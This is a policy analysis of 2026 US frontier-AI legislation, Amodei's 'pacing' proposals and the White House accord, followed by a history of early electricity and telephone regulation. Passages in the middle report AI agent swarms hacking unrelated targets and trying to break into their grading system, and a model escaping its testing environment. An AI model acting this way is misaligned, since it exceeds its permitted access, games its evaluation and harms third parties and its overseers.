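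Defining a law's terms can also cause long delays. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Khan also worried about who would write the tests. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop them with AI companies, which would give those companies a say in what counts as dangerous.

Khan was especially critical of the rule that lets a developer release a model if CAISI runs late, because it would make the test least effective when CAISI was busiest. Khan argued that a limited extension would be safer than automatic permission. Khan also questioned the need for a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers, since the government could probably test their models itself.

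The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these problems by borrowing from state laws, which already define frameworks and incidents. But its timetable could create the gap Khan described. The ban on enforcing state laws has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the Commerce Department would have six months to set up a way to report incidents. Very large developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one with room for them. (The ban applies to laws that impose "new substantive obligations", so California might argue that its existing law survives.)

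The verifiers would also have to judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. That means estimating both, and the bill leaves the choice of method largely to the verifiers and the department that licenses them. Anthropic's proposal has a similar weakness. The company wanted independent evaluators at work within six months, but admitted that a mature field of evaluators didn't yet exist.

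### Mythos, the essay and the tracing test

The announcement of Mythos did more than either company's proposal to put federal testing on the agenda. It came before the executive order and the draft bill, and Trahan named it as a motive. Obernolte already wanted a bill, but without Mythos he might not have found a Democratic partner that spring. But the announcement can't explain the bill's contents, because a model's strong hacking abilities don't imply any particular compute threshold or audit rule.

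A product announcement influences policy differently from an essay. Officials would have had to respond to a model like Mythos even if Amodei had never written about policy. The two overlap somewhat here, because Anthropic chose to describe the model as too dangerous to release, and that description was itself an argument about risk.

Amodei's June essay came too late to influence the executive order or the draft, but it could have influenced the bill. Three changes brought the bill closer to Anthropic's framework than the draft had been. The bill added a power to suspend models, limited the preemption of state laws to specific functions, and counted AI spending as well as revenue when deciding which developers to cover. It also uses Anthropic's figure of $1 billion, though over three years instead of one. Trahan had said on 10 June that she was still considering the right threshold, so the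 company's paper came out while it could still influence that choice.

Each change has another plausible cause. The Fable 5 dispute is an obvious reason to write an emergency power with a right to a hearing. Hawley and Blumenthal had also introduced a bill in autumn 2025 that would have made developers submit their most advanced AI for evaluation, as Fortune (2026) noted. Many critics wanted narrower preemption, and Trahan said she had taken Public Knowledge's objections to the draft seriously and worked to address them, according to Capitol Releases. The $1 billion figure is weak evidence of influence because it is a round number.

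In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors didn't credit either company's proposal. Representative Scott Peters thanked researchers, experts and civil society. Representative Erin Houchin pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. The Office of Rep. Scott Franklin's *Franklin Celebrates Introduction Of Frontier Act To Advance American AI Leadership* traced the bill to the recommendations of an earlier House task force.

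Anthropic's framework would limit preemption to functions that "Congress has expressly chosen to occupy". That wording isn't in the bill, but Americans for Responsible Innovation used the same phrase in its own proposal, followed by a very similar list of examples. One probably copied the other, or both drew on a common source, but it isn't clear who wrote it first.

Anthropic's clearest influence on the FRONTIER Act long predates the essay. The bill uses California's definition of a safety framework, whose wording probably goes back to Anthropic's 2023 announcement of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Bullock had already noticed that parts of the June draft copied California's law almost word for word.

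Congress would probably have produced a similar bill without Amodei's June essay, though perhaps with a weaker emergency power. OpenAI's blueprint seems to have mattered even less, since the bill dropped the blueprint's main proposal. Of these measures, only the president's voluntary testing programme has taken effect, and it came before both documents.

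## The September 2026 call to slow AI development and the White House accord

In June 2026 Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block individual dangerous models. On 12 September his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing across the whole industry, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Seventeen days later President Trump, who had just called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic.

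### What came before the essay

Others had raised the idea before Amodei. By late June, the Anthropic Institute, part of his company, had written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one signer, Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The slower rate could still exceed today's because the signers expected AI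 development to speed up sharply once AI could do most of the work of building better AI. They wanted to prevent part of that acceleration.

Another incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. In Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that they had not been asked to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The testing organisation METR published an investigation in late August.

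The incident mattered politically because lawmakers could point to an attack that had already happened and that outsiders had examined. Amodei's warnings about bioweapons and unemployment were forecasts, which a sceptical senator could dismiss as one executive's opinion.

Researchers' warnings added to the alarm in the days before the essay. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, said AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior employee there, agreed and put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) describes the result as mass panic and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. That weekend Altman announced that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, "given everything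 happening with safety".

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

Amodei thought that pausing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when campaigners first proposed it, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very effectively. He wrote that studying them to learn how to control later models was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

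Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) had made progress much faster since about the summer of 2026. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6–12 months, a swarm that behaved just as badly but was more capable could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers now had models worth studying.

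His explanation of how researchers would use the time is stronger than the forecast, which comes with no calculation. His view also changed less than it seems. He had already accepted in his 2023 Senate testimony that safety standards might slow AI down as a side effect, and three years later he made slowing down the aim.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

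- Embedded evaluators: outside examiners with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company, check that it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this immediately and asked governments to make other companies follow.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult without government support.
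- Global coordination: democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

### Rivals, Congress and the president respond

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably to the call. Axios reported in December that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also backed it. Their general support did not commit any of them to a particular speed.

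Members of Congress mostly cited the incident and the researchers' warnings, which reached them at the same time as the essay. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their 2025 bill, which would have the government evaluate advanced AI. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. They added that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", which was closer to a criticism of the companies than an endorsement of Amodei. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a human-operated "kill switch". Obernolte and Trahan kept campaigning for their FRONTIER Act.

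Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The article came out only two days after the essay, so the negotiators had probably settled on those ideas earlier.

But Congress had little time to act because it was about to recess until after the midterm elections on 3 November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Johnson wouldn't promise any action and warned against smothering American innovation. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had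 essentially gone.

Trump was more hostile. In a post on 14 September, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Dick Durbin had made a similar remark at Altman's 2023 hearing, but Trump treated the call for regulation as a reason for suspicion.

### What the accord contains

On 29 September Trump hosted the executives at the White House. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies with frontier models should have:

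- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

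The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

| | Amodei's essay | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside examiners | Inside each company, with employee-like access | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Common standards | Agreed among companies in democracies | Companies meet regularly to write them |
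| Limit on the pace of development | Yes | None reported |
| Coordination with China | Yes, as far as possible | None reported |
| Penalty | Not specified | None reported |
| Legal force | Governments should require evaluators | Voluntary |

The accord includes outside auditing, but apparently no commitment on pacing and no penalty. It created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Writing about the accord two months later, Amodei credited it only with supporting steps similar to his embedded evaluators, though he would have had good reason to mention a commitment on pacing if he had won one.

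Even that similarity is loose. An annual audit of a company's controls could satisfy the accord, whereas Amodei wanted examiners who would stay at the company and watch how it trains its models as well as test the finished ones.

Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Johnson also attended and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

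The same day, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. The Senate didn't vote on the bill, so the objection doesn't show that a majority opposed it. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate's wider bipartisan talks had also stalled by that morning.

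Amodei's third step made a little progress and then met resistance. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Within days of the accord, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Who decides what to call AI?

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies must prefer the new term, or "SI", in official documents and communications. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists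 Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

AI executives had helped make the word "superintelligence" familiar, though they didn't invent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known book called *Superintelligence* in 2014, OpenAI's leaders wrote about governing superintelligence in 2023, and Zuckerberg promised it to Meta's users in 2025. They all meant a future AI far more capable than people, but Trump's order uses the term for everything the government used to call AI, including mail-sorting software.

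The president therefore used the industry's term "superintelligence" without its original meaning. This creates a practical problem for anyone who wants special rules for superintelligence, as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023, because federal documents no longer use the word specifically for the systems that worried them. The new usage also makes AI sound like an achievement, which suits an administration that wants to encourage it.

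The order did not change existing laws, which still refer to artificial intelligence, so Trump had to ask Congress to amend them. Companies remain free to say "AI", as Amodei's November essay does throughout, except when it gives the accord's title. The accord still concerns "frontier" models, a term the companies helped to define. An executive order can quickly rename the whole field, but officials seem to rely more on the industry for the technical terms that decide which models a rule covers.

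### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with an outline for legislation. By then Anthropic had gone public, in the largest initial public offering on record. He named five principles:

- risk assessments, some of which California's SB 53 already requires;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
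- pacing of frontier development in general.

He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training. His company's June framework had focused on the release of models, but acting then would be too late if a model was dangerous while still inside the company. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The speed limit is the most novel idea. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If AI's help let a company produce a new generation every six months, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a third. If the cycle fell to two weeks, the same wait would make it about five times as long. The rule would therefore have the greatest effect when self-improvement was fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people are most likely to lose control. It would work less well if the company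 could make rapid progress with its older models during the wait, and regulators would have to decide what counts as "much stronger".

Amodei announced several voluntary steps as well:

- Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continued.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
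- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposed for the law. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic had already said that pausing alone would mainly change which company was ahead. The steps are better evidence that Amodei is sincere than that they will improve safety much.

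On two other questions, Amodei gave up things that big companies usually want. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. In his essay he also supported the three chip-control measures in the defence bill, so he wanted to slow Chinese companies more than American ones.

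Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. More usefully, Leicht (2026) had argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, twelve days before the essay appeared, that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. Amodei's waiting period partly answers this criticism, but his fifth principle, "pacing the frontier", is much vaguer.

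Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were preparing for this even as Trump welcomed them to the White House. Committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and write bills, and Lieu has suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto anything that passes. A narrow safety law with Republican sponsors, such as the FRONTIER Act, looks possible, but a legal limit on the speed of AI development looks unlikely while Trump is president, unless there is a much worse incident.

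### Can the industry police itself?

Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but that the AI industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the law requires them and matter only because the government can impose large fines.

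Karpf also worries about evaluators' pay. If they earn a fraction of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at the company, but they won't be independent if the company's backers pay them similar salaries. He expects something like the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

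The Enron comparison supports only part of his argument. American law already required listed companies to have outside auditors in 2001, and Enron had one, so a legal requirement alone isn't enough. It also matters who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor's work. Anthropic's June framework suggested that the government could assign evaluators, but the voluntary arrangement has no such protection.

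Karpf wrote before Anthropic announced its terms. In October the company gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with four organisations in November, and it can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. These are real concessions, but either company could presumably end its arrangement if the reports became too embarrassing.

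Amodei agrees with more of this than Karpf acknowledges, since even the September essay asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. Karpf replies that Amodei supports rules that match what Anthropic already does and so give it an advantage. That criticism fits the evaluator requirement well but the speed limit less well, because a company ahead of its rivals in automated research would have the most to lose from waiting.

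Wimbish and Dayen, writing in *The American Prospect*, regard an agreement among the largest AI companies to moderate their progress as a cartel. They point to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to write the industry's standards. They suggest the real motive may be financial, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend so heavily. A slower race would save money on training, but it would do so even if the safety concerns were genuine, so a financial motive doesn't show whether slowing down is wise.

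Their alternative is to use existing law. Karpf cites a similar point from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. It can also act against companies that deceive the public, which might include companies that break their promises in the accord. These powers are useful and need no vote in Congress. But they mostly apply after harm has occurred, and a court can't usefully fine a company for a catastrophe it couldn't pay for. Existing law also doesn't specify when a company should wait before it trains a model. Amodei's answer in Part 2 is regulation in addition to liability, which seems right if the risk is anywhere near as large as he thinks.

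### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is usually one of these. Felstead explains that a pact among AI companies to stop developing and releasing models could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

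The legal risk of a slowdown depends on how the companies arrange it. A company that slows down on its own has no agreement with anyone, so Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay raise little difficulty. A formal pact between companies carries the most risk. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, compliance checks and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, who tells each one when to stop, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still hold back another company's product.

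Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because low prices might lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called the association's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because a losing defendant pays three times the damages and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

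The president's approval wouldn't remove the problem either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise petrol prices by saying that federal officials had known of it and gone along with it. The accord is probably legal as it stands, since competitors are generally allowed to agree on safety standards. But if the companies discussed release dates at their regular meetings, the president's signature would give them little protection.

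Congress could fix the antitrust problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or, as Felstead prefers, by requiring companies to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption idea "a ruse" on the industry's part. A legal requirement would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The government would also set the speed, which answers much of the cartel objection. Amodei's September essay left a large role for agreements among companies. The later plan is clearly better on this point because the speed limit in Part 2 would be a legal requirement.

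### Applying the tracing test

The September essay came before the accord and could have influenced it, but the ideas they share aren't unique to the essay. Illinois had already required independent audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed outside review in June. The accord's layers (controls, an internal check, an outside auditor and a board committee) are standard in large companies, especially banks. The reported terms don't include employee-like access or a limit on speed, the ideas that would have suggested Amodei's influence.

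No official seems to have credited the essay. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the agent swarms, and Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry could police itself, which was nearly the opposite of what Amodei wanted. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had also all disclosed cases of models reaching systems they weren't supposed to, and one of the accord's promises covers that behaviour. Those incidents would have been enough to explain the accord. The White House would probably have wanted an agreement before the midterms even if Amodei had published nothing, though his essay and his rivals' support for it made it harder for the administration to do nothing.

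The word "pacing" came from the employees' letter, and Amodei popularized it. His clearest influence was on companies, since OpenAI took on embedded evaluators two months after he proposed them, though the accord, which OpenAI had also signed, may have contributed. It is too early to judge whether any of this will last. So far, the only speed limit in effect seems to be Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which the company can drop at any time.

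## Electricity and telephones: executives who asked for state regulation

Executives in older industries asked for regulation long before Altman and Amodei did. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company, told other electricity executives that public authorities should set their prices. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, wrote in the company's annual report for 1907 that he accepted public control of the telephone industry. Both men wanted protection from competition in return. By the early 1920s most American states had commissions that regulated electricity and telephones on roughly those terms.

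### Insull's offer

Insull began as Thomas Edison's private secretary. On 7 June 1898, he addressed the convention of the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade group, as its president. He proposed that public bodies fix each company's charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit" and that the company get exclusive control of its territory in exchange. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints the text.

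Insull based his argument on the cost of borrowing. An electric company has to pay for its power station and wires before it sells anything, and he considered interest by far the largest part of its costs. He argued that competition frightened investors into charging more and led companies to build two sets of equipment where one would do. He thought the rivals always merged eventually, leaving customers to pay for both sets.

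Suppose a company borrows $1 million to serve 10,000 customers. At 5% interest, each customer has to cover $5 a year in interest. If a rival spends the same amount on a second plant and takes half the customers, and lenders respond to the added risk by charging 8%, the figure rises to $16. Customers would benefit from competition only if it saved each of them more than $11 a year on everything else. But a company with no rivals could charge far more than its costs, so Insull paired the exclusive territory with public control of prices.

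He also worried about city ownership, which he discussed at the start of his speech and called "municipal socialism." Cities had a good deal of power even over private electric companies, which needed a permit, or franchise, to run wires along the streets. Many cities gave franchises to several companies at once. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) reports that some officials threatened to let in a rival unless they got a bribe. Between 1900 and 1909, many states also let cities set rates directly, according to the economic historian Werner Troesken, quoted in *Public Service Commission from Where?* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2016). A company couldn't move a power station once it had built one, so a city could push rates below what investors needed to get their money back.

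A state commission offered investors some relief from this. It was further from city politics, and it had to deliberate in public and keep records, which made bribery harder to hide. It also suited the technology better. Alternating current let companies send power over long distances, and Lyon and Wilson estimate that by 1917 each of the most efficient plants could serve about a third of an average state's population. A company that supplied dozens of towns would rather deal with one state regulator than with one in each town.

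In the 1898 speech, however, Insull spoke of "public bodies", wanted franchises that preserved "municipal control", and mentioned commissions only in passing, without asking for a state one. He campaigned for state regulation later, and *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (McDonald, 1958) describes him as fighting for it "hard and effectively". Massachusetts already had state regulation before the speech, having created a board for gas companies in 1885 and extended regulation to electricity in 1887. According to Bradley, the Boston Gas Company wrote most of the draft of the 1885 law.

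### Wisconsin and New York in 1907

Most other electricity executives opposed Insull's proposal at first. The association set up committees in 1904 and 1906 and issued a report in 1907, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence*. Politicians were already acting by then.

In Wisconsin, Robert La Follette made utility regulation an important part of his campaign for governor, taking advantage of public anger at Milwaukee's streetcar and electric company. After he won, he gave other reforms priority, but the anger lasted. According to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*, utility executives eventually decided to support state regulation because the cities might treat them worse. In 1906 Progressive legislators asked John Commons, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, to draft a law.

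Commons is the closest link between Insull and the law. He and Insull had both taken part in a large study of public and private utilities for the National Civic Federation, which brought together business leaders, union leaders and reformers. McDonald notes that Commons drew on this experience when he wrote Wisconsin's law, but that doesn't show who persuaded whom. The study's conclusions also came out too late to prompt the legislators, since *Municipal Notes*, a 1907 news column, reported that Wisconsin and New York had passed their laws while the federation was still finishing its report.

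Wisconsin's commission could set rates, approve new generating capacity and control the sale of a utility's shares and bonds. The law also gave utilities, in effect, the exclusive territory Insull wanted. Where a utility already held the new kind of permit, a city couldn't license a second utility unless the commission found that the public needed it. *Regulation of Public Utilities*, which compared the state laws, concluded that this gave the commission "full power to prohibit competition", subject to review by the courts. The provision didn't cover telephone companies. Cities could still end a franchise by buying the company, a power Insull must have disliked.

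New York had created a gas and electricity commission in 1905, after an investigation of high prices in New York City, and replaced it with stronger commissions in 1907. Charles Evans Hughes, the lawyer who led the investigation, was governor by then. Twenty-seven more states passed similar laws by 1914, according to Geddes's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*. Insull's state, Illinois, did not pass one until 1913. The National Civic Federation's *Draft Bill for the Regulation of Public Utilities* (1914) was published after most of the states had acted.

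### Vail and the single telephone system

AT&T was losing market share, which gave it a more urgent reason than Insull had to dislike competition. The main patents of the Bell System, AT&T's network of local companies, expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies started up. Bell's share fell to 55.5% in 1902 and 49.2% in 1907, according to Yamaguchi's Japanese-language study *The Bell System in the Vail Era*. In 1907 bankers led by J. P. Morgan took control of AT&T and made Vail its president.

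Vail agreed with Insull that duplicate equipment was wasteful, and he added an argument that applied only to networks. In the annual report for 1907, he pointed out that a telephone is worth more to its owner when it can reach more people. In a town with two unconnected systems, a shop that wanted calls from everyone had to pay for both. People were saying that if there was to be no competition, there should be public control, and Vail had no serious objection as long as the control was "independent, intelligent, considerate, thorough and just".

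Vail went further in the report for 1910. He wrote that public control had "come to stay" and was incompatible with aggressive competition. He argued that a state that regulated a telephone company should also protect it from rivals that served only the profitable customers. He expected good regulation to end the demand for state ownership. A newspaper article headed *For Public Control* reported that nobody in financial circles had expected such a frank statement. Vail's slogan also promised "universal service". Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition* explains that he meant every subscriber could reach every other, not that telephones would be cheap.

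Vail had been more candid in 1906. *The Competitive Years*, a history of the telephone business from 1894 to 1914, quotes him passing on the advice of a former city official who worked for the company. The official thought regulation was inevitable and that AT&T might get "much less onerous" terms by agreeing to it early than by resisting. Like Richard Olney's letter about the railroad commission, this is good evidence of what the company hoped for.

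There is also evidence that AT&T was reacting to events. States had begun to regulate telephones in 1904, and the company had fought the first laws in court. Under Vail, it set up an office to advise state legislators and kept in close touch with the commissions and their staff. Thirty-one states created commissions with power over telephones between 1910 and 1920. *The Competitive Years* describes regulators who knew too little about the technology or its costs to judge whether one network was better than several. They generally favoured a single network and set local rates closer to Bell's prices than to the independents' lower ones. Many independents also supported regulation because it protected their territories.

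Congress paid less attention. In 1910 it gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, power over interstate telephone service. It did so through a floor amendment, without having held hearings on telephones. The commission considered only four telephone rate cases in the next 24 years.

Meanwhile AT&T was buying its competitors, along with a controlling share of the telegraph company Western Union, and the Justice Department threatened an antitrust suit. On 19 December 1913, AT&T settled by promising to sell its Western Union stock, stop buying competing telephone companies, and connect the independent companies to its long-distance lines. The Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* puts the value of the stock at $30 million. The promise became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after the AT&T vice-president who made it.

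The promise to stop buying competitors didn't last long. In 1914 the attorney general decided that competing exchanges in the same town could still merge, even if one belonged to Bell. From 1917 AT&T could buy competitors if it sold as many telephones to other independents as it acquired, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The federal government took over the network in August 1918, during the First World War, and returned it the following year. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 let the Interstate Commerce Commission exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. Congress had accepted Vail's argument that regulation could replace competition. By 1934 AT&T had more than three-quarters of the country's telephones.

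Regulation only partly explains AT&T's recovery. Gabel, in *Competition in a Network Industry*, attributes the recovery to predatory tactics against new companies, and argues that these tactics worked because of government rules and the independents' difficulty in raising money.

### Did customers or companies gain?

Economists have tested this mostly on electricity. George Stigler and Claire Friedland published the first statistical study in 1962, nine years before Stigler's general theory of regulation. They compared states with and without regulatory commissions in the early 1920s, when about a third still had none. After they allowed for income, city population, fuel prices and hydroelectric power, electricity prices in the two groups differed by less than 5%. This was startling because most economists had assumed that commissions cut prices a great deal.

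The economist Sam Peltzman explains in Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993) that Stigler and Friedland's estimate was also too small, because they had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1 and used the wrong kind of logarithm. The corrected figures imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. But the statistical evidence for an effect on prices was still weak, so chance could explain the price difference.

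In *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978), Gregg Jarrell found that states with lower prices and profits regulated first, although legislators trying to protect customers from monopolies should have started where both were highest. Geddes reports that before regulation, the states that acted between 1912 and 1917 had prices 45% lower than the states that acted later, profits 30% lower and output per person 25% higher. After regulation, prices in the early states rose by 25% and profits by 40%. Jarrell concluded that the companies had wanted commissions in order to escape competition.

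One study therefore has commissions lowering prices by a quarter, and the other has them raising prices by a quarter. The two fit together better than they seem to. If the later states' price is 100, the early states started at 55, and a 25% rise takes them to about 69. They would still have been roughly 30% cheaper, so a comparison made in the early 1920s would credit the commissions with low prices that came from earlier competition. (This is only rough arithmetic, since the two studies grouped the states differently. It also treats the 25% as a rise relative to other states. Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell's result as prices that fell more slowly than elsewhere.)

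Jarrell's study has its own weakness. Unusually low prices may come from a price war that companies can't sustain, in which case prices would have risen even without a commission. Still, Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, used data over time and also found that regulators responded more to the companies' concerns, stepping in when prices and profits fell.

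Later researchers offered a more favourable explanation of the same prices. Christopher Knittel found in 2006 that states also tended to regulate early if they were short of generating capacity or if few homes had electricity, which suggests that legislators wanted companies to build more. In 2008 John Neufeld found that states with more capacity per person regulated earlier. Knowledge Problem's *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation* discusses his explanation, which is that companies wanted to protect their existing investments from city governments and weren't necessarily after monopoly profits. Prices may have had to rise before anyone would lend to the industry on reasonable terms.

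Lyon and Wilson tested whether commissions mainly reassured investors, which should have led companies to build more capacity, or mainly protected monopolies, which should have led them to restrict output to keep prices up, and so build less. Using census data from 1902 to 1937, they found that companies built less under state regulation. Without it, private generating capacity grew by about 120% every five years on average. One of their estimates puts growth under state regulation 46 percentage points lower. Another implies that the average regulated state would have had 75% more capacity in 1937 without regulation. The effect was largest in fast-growing states, at 195% for California compared with 2% for New Hampshire.

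These estimates are uncertain, because the 46-point figure is only marginally significant and the effect nearly disappears if the model doesn't allow for lasting differences between states. Insull had also promised that exclusive territories would prevent duplicate plants, so some of the missing capacity may be the saving he predicted. Lyon and Wilson partly answer this objection with their finding that output also grew more slowly, although an earlier study had pointed somewhat the other way. On balance, the companies probably gained at their customers' expense in states where they had faced real competition, but the case is much weaker for places where one company already had a monopoly.

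### Did reformers or executives drive the laws?

Higher profits don't prove that Insull or Vail brought about the commissions, and the usual rival explanation is that reformers did. State regulation of insurance and securities also surged between 1907 and 1913, which points to a general political movement. Lyon and Wilson agree that this movement played an important part, though they think the utilities captured the commissions. In Wisconsin, the executives supported regulation after the public had become angry. Many large businesses also wanted telephone regulation because they were tired of paying for two systems.

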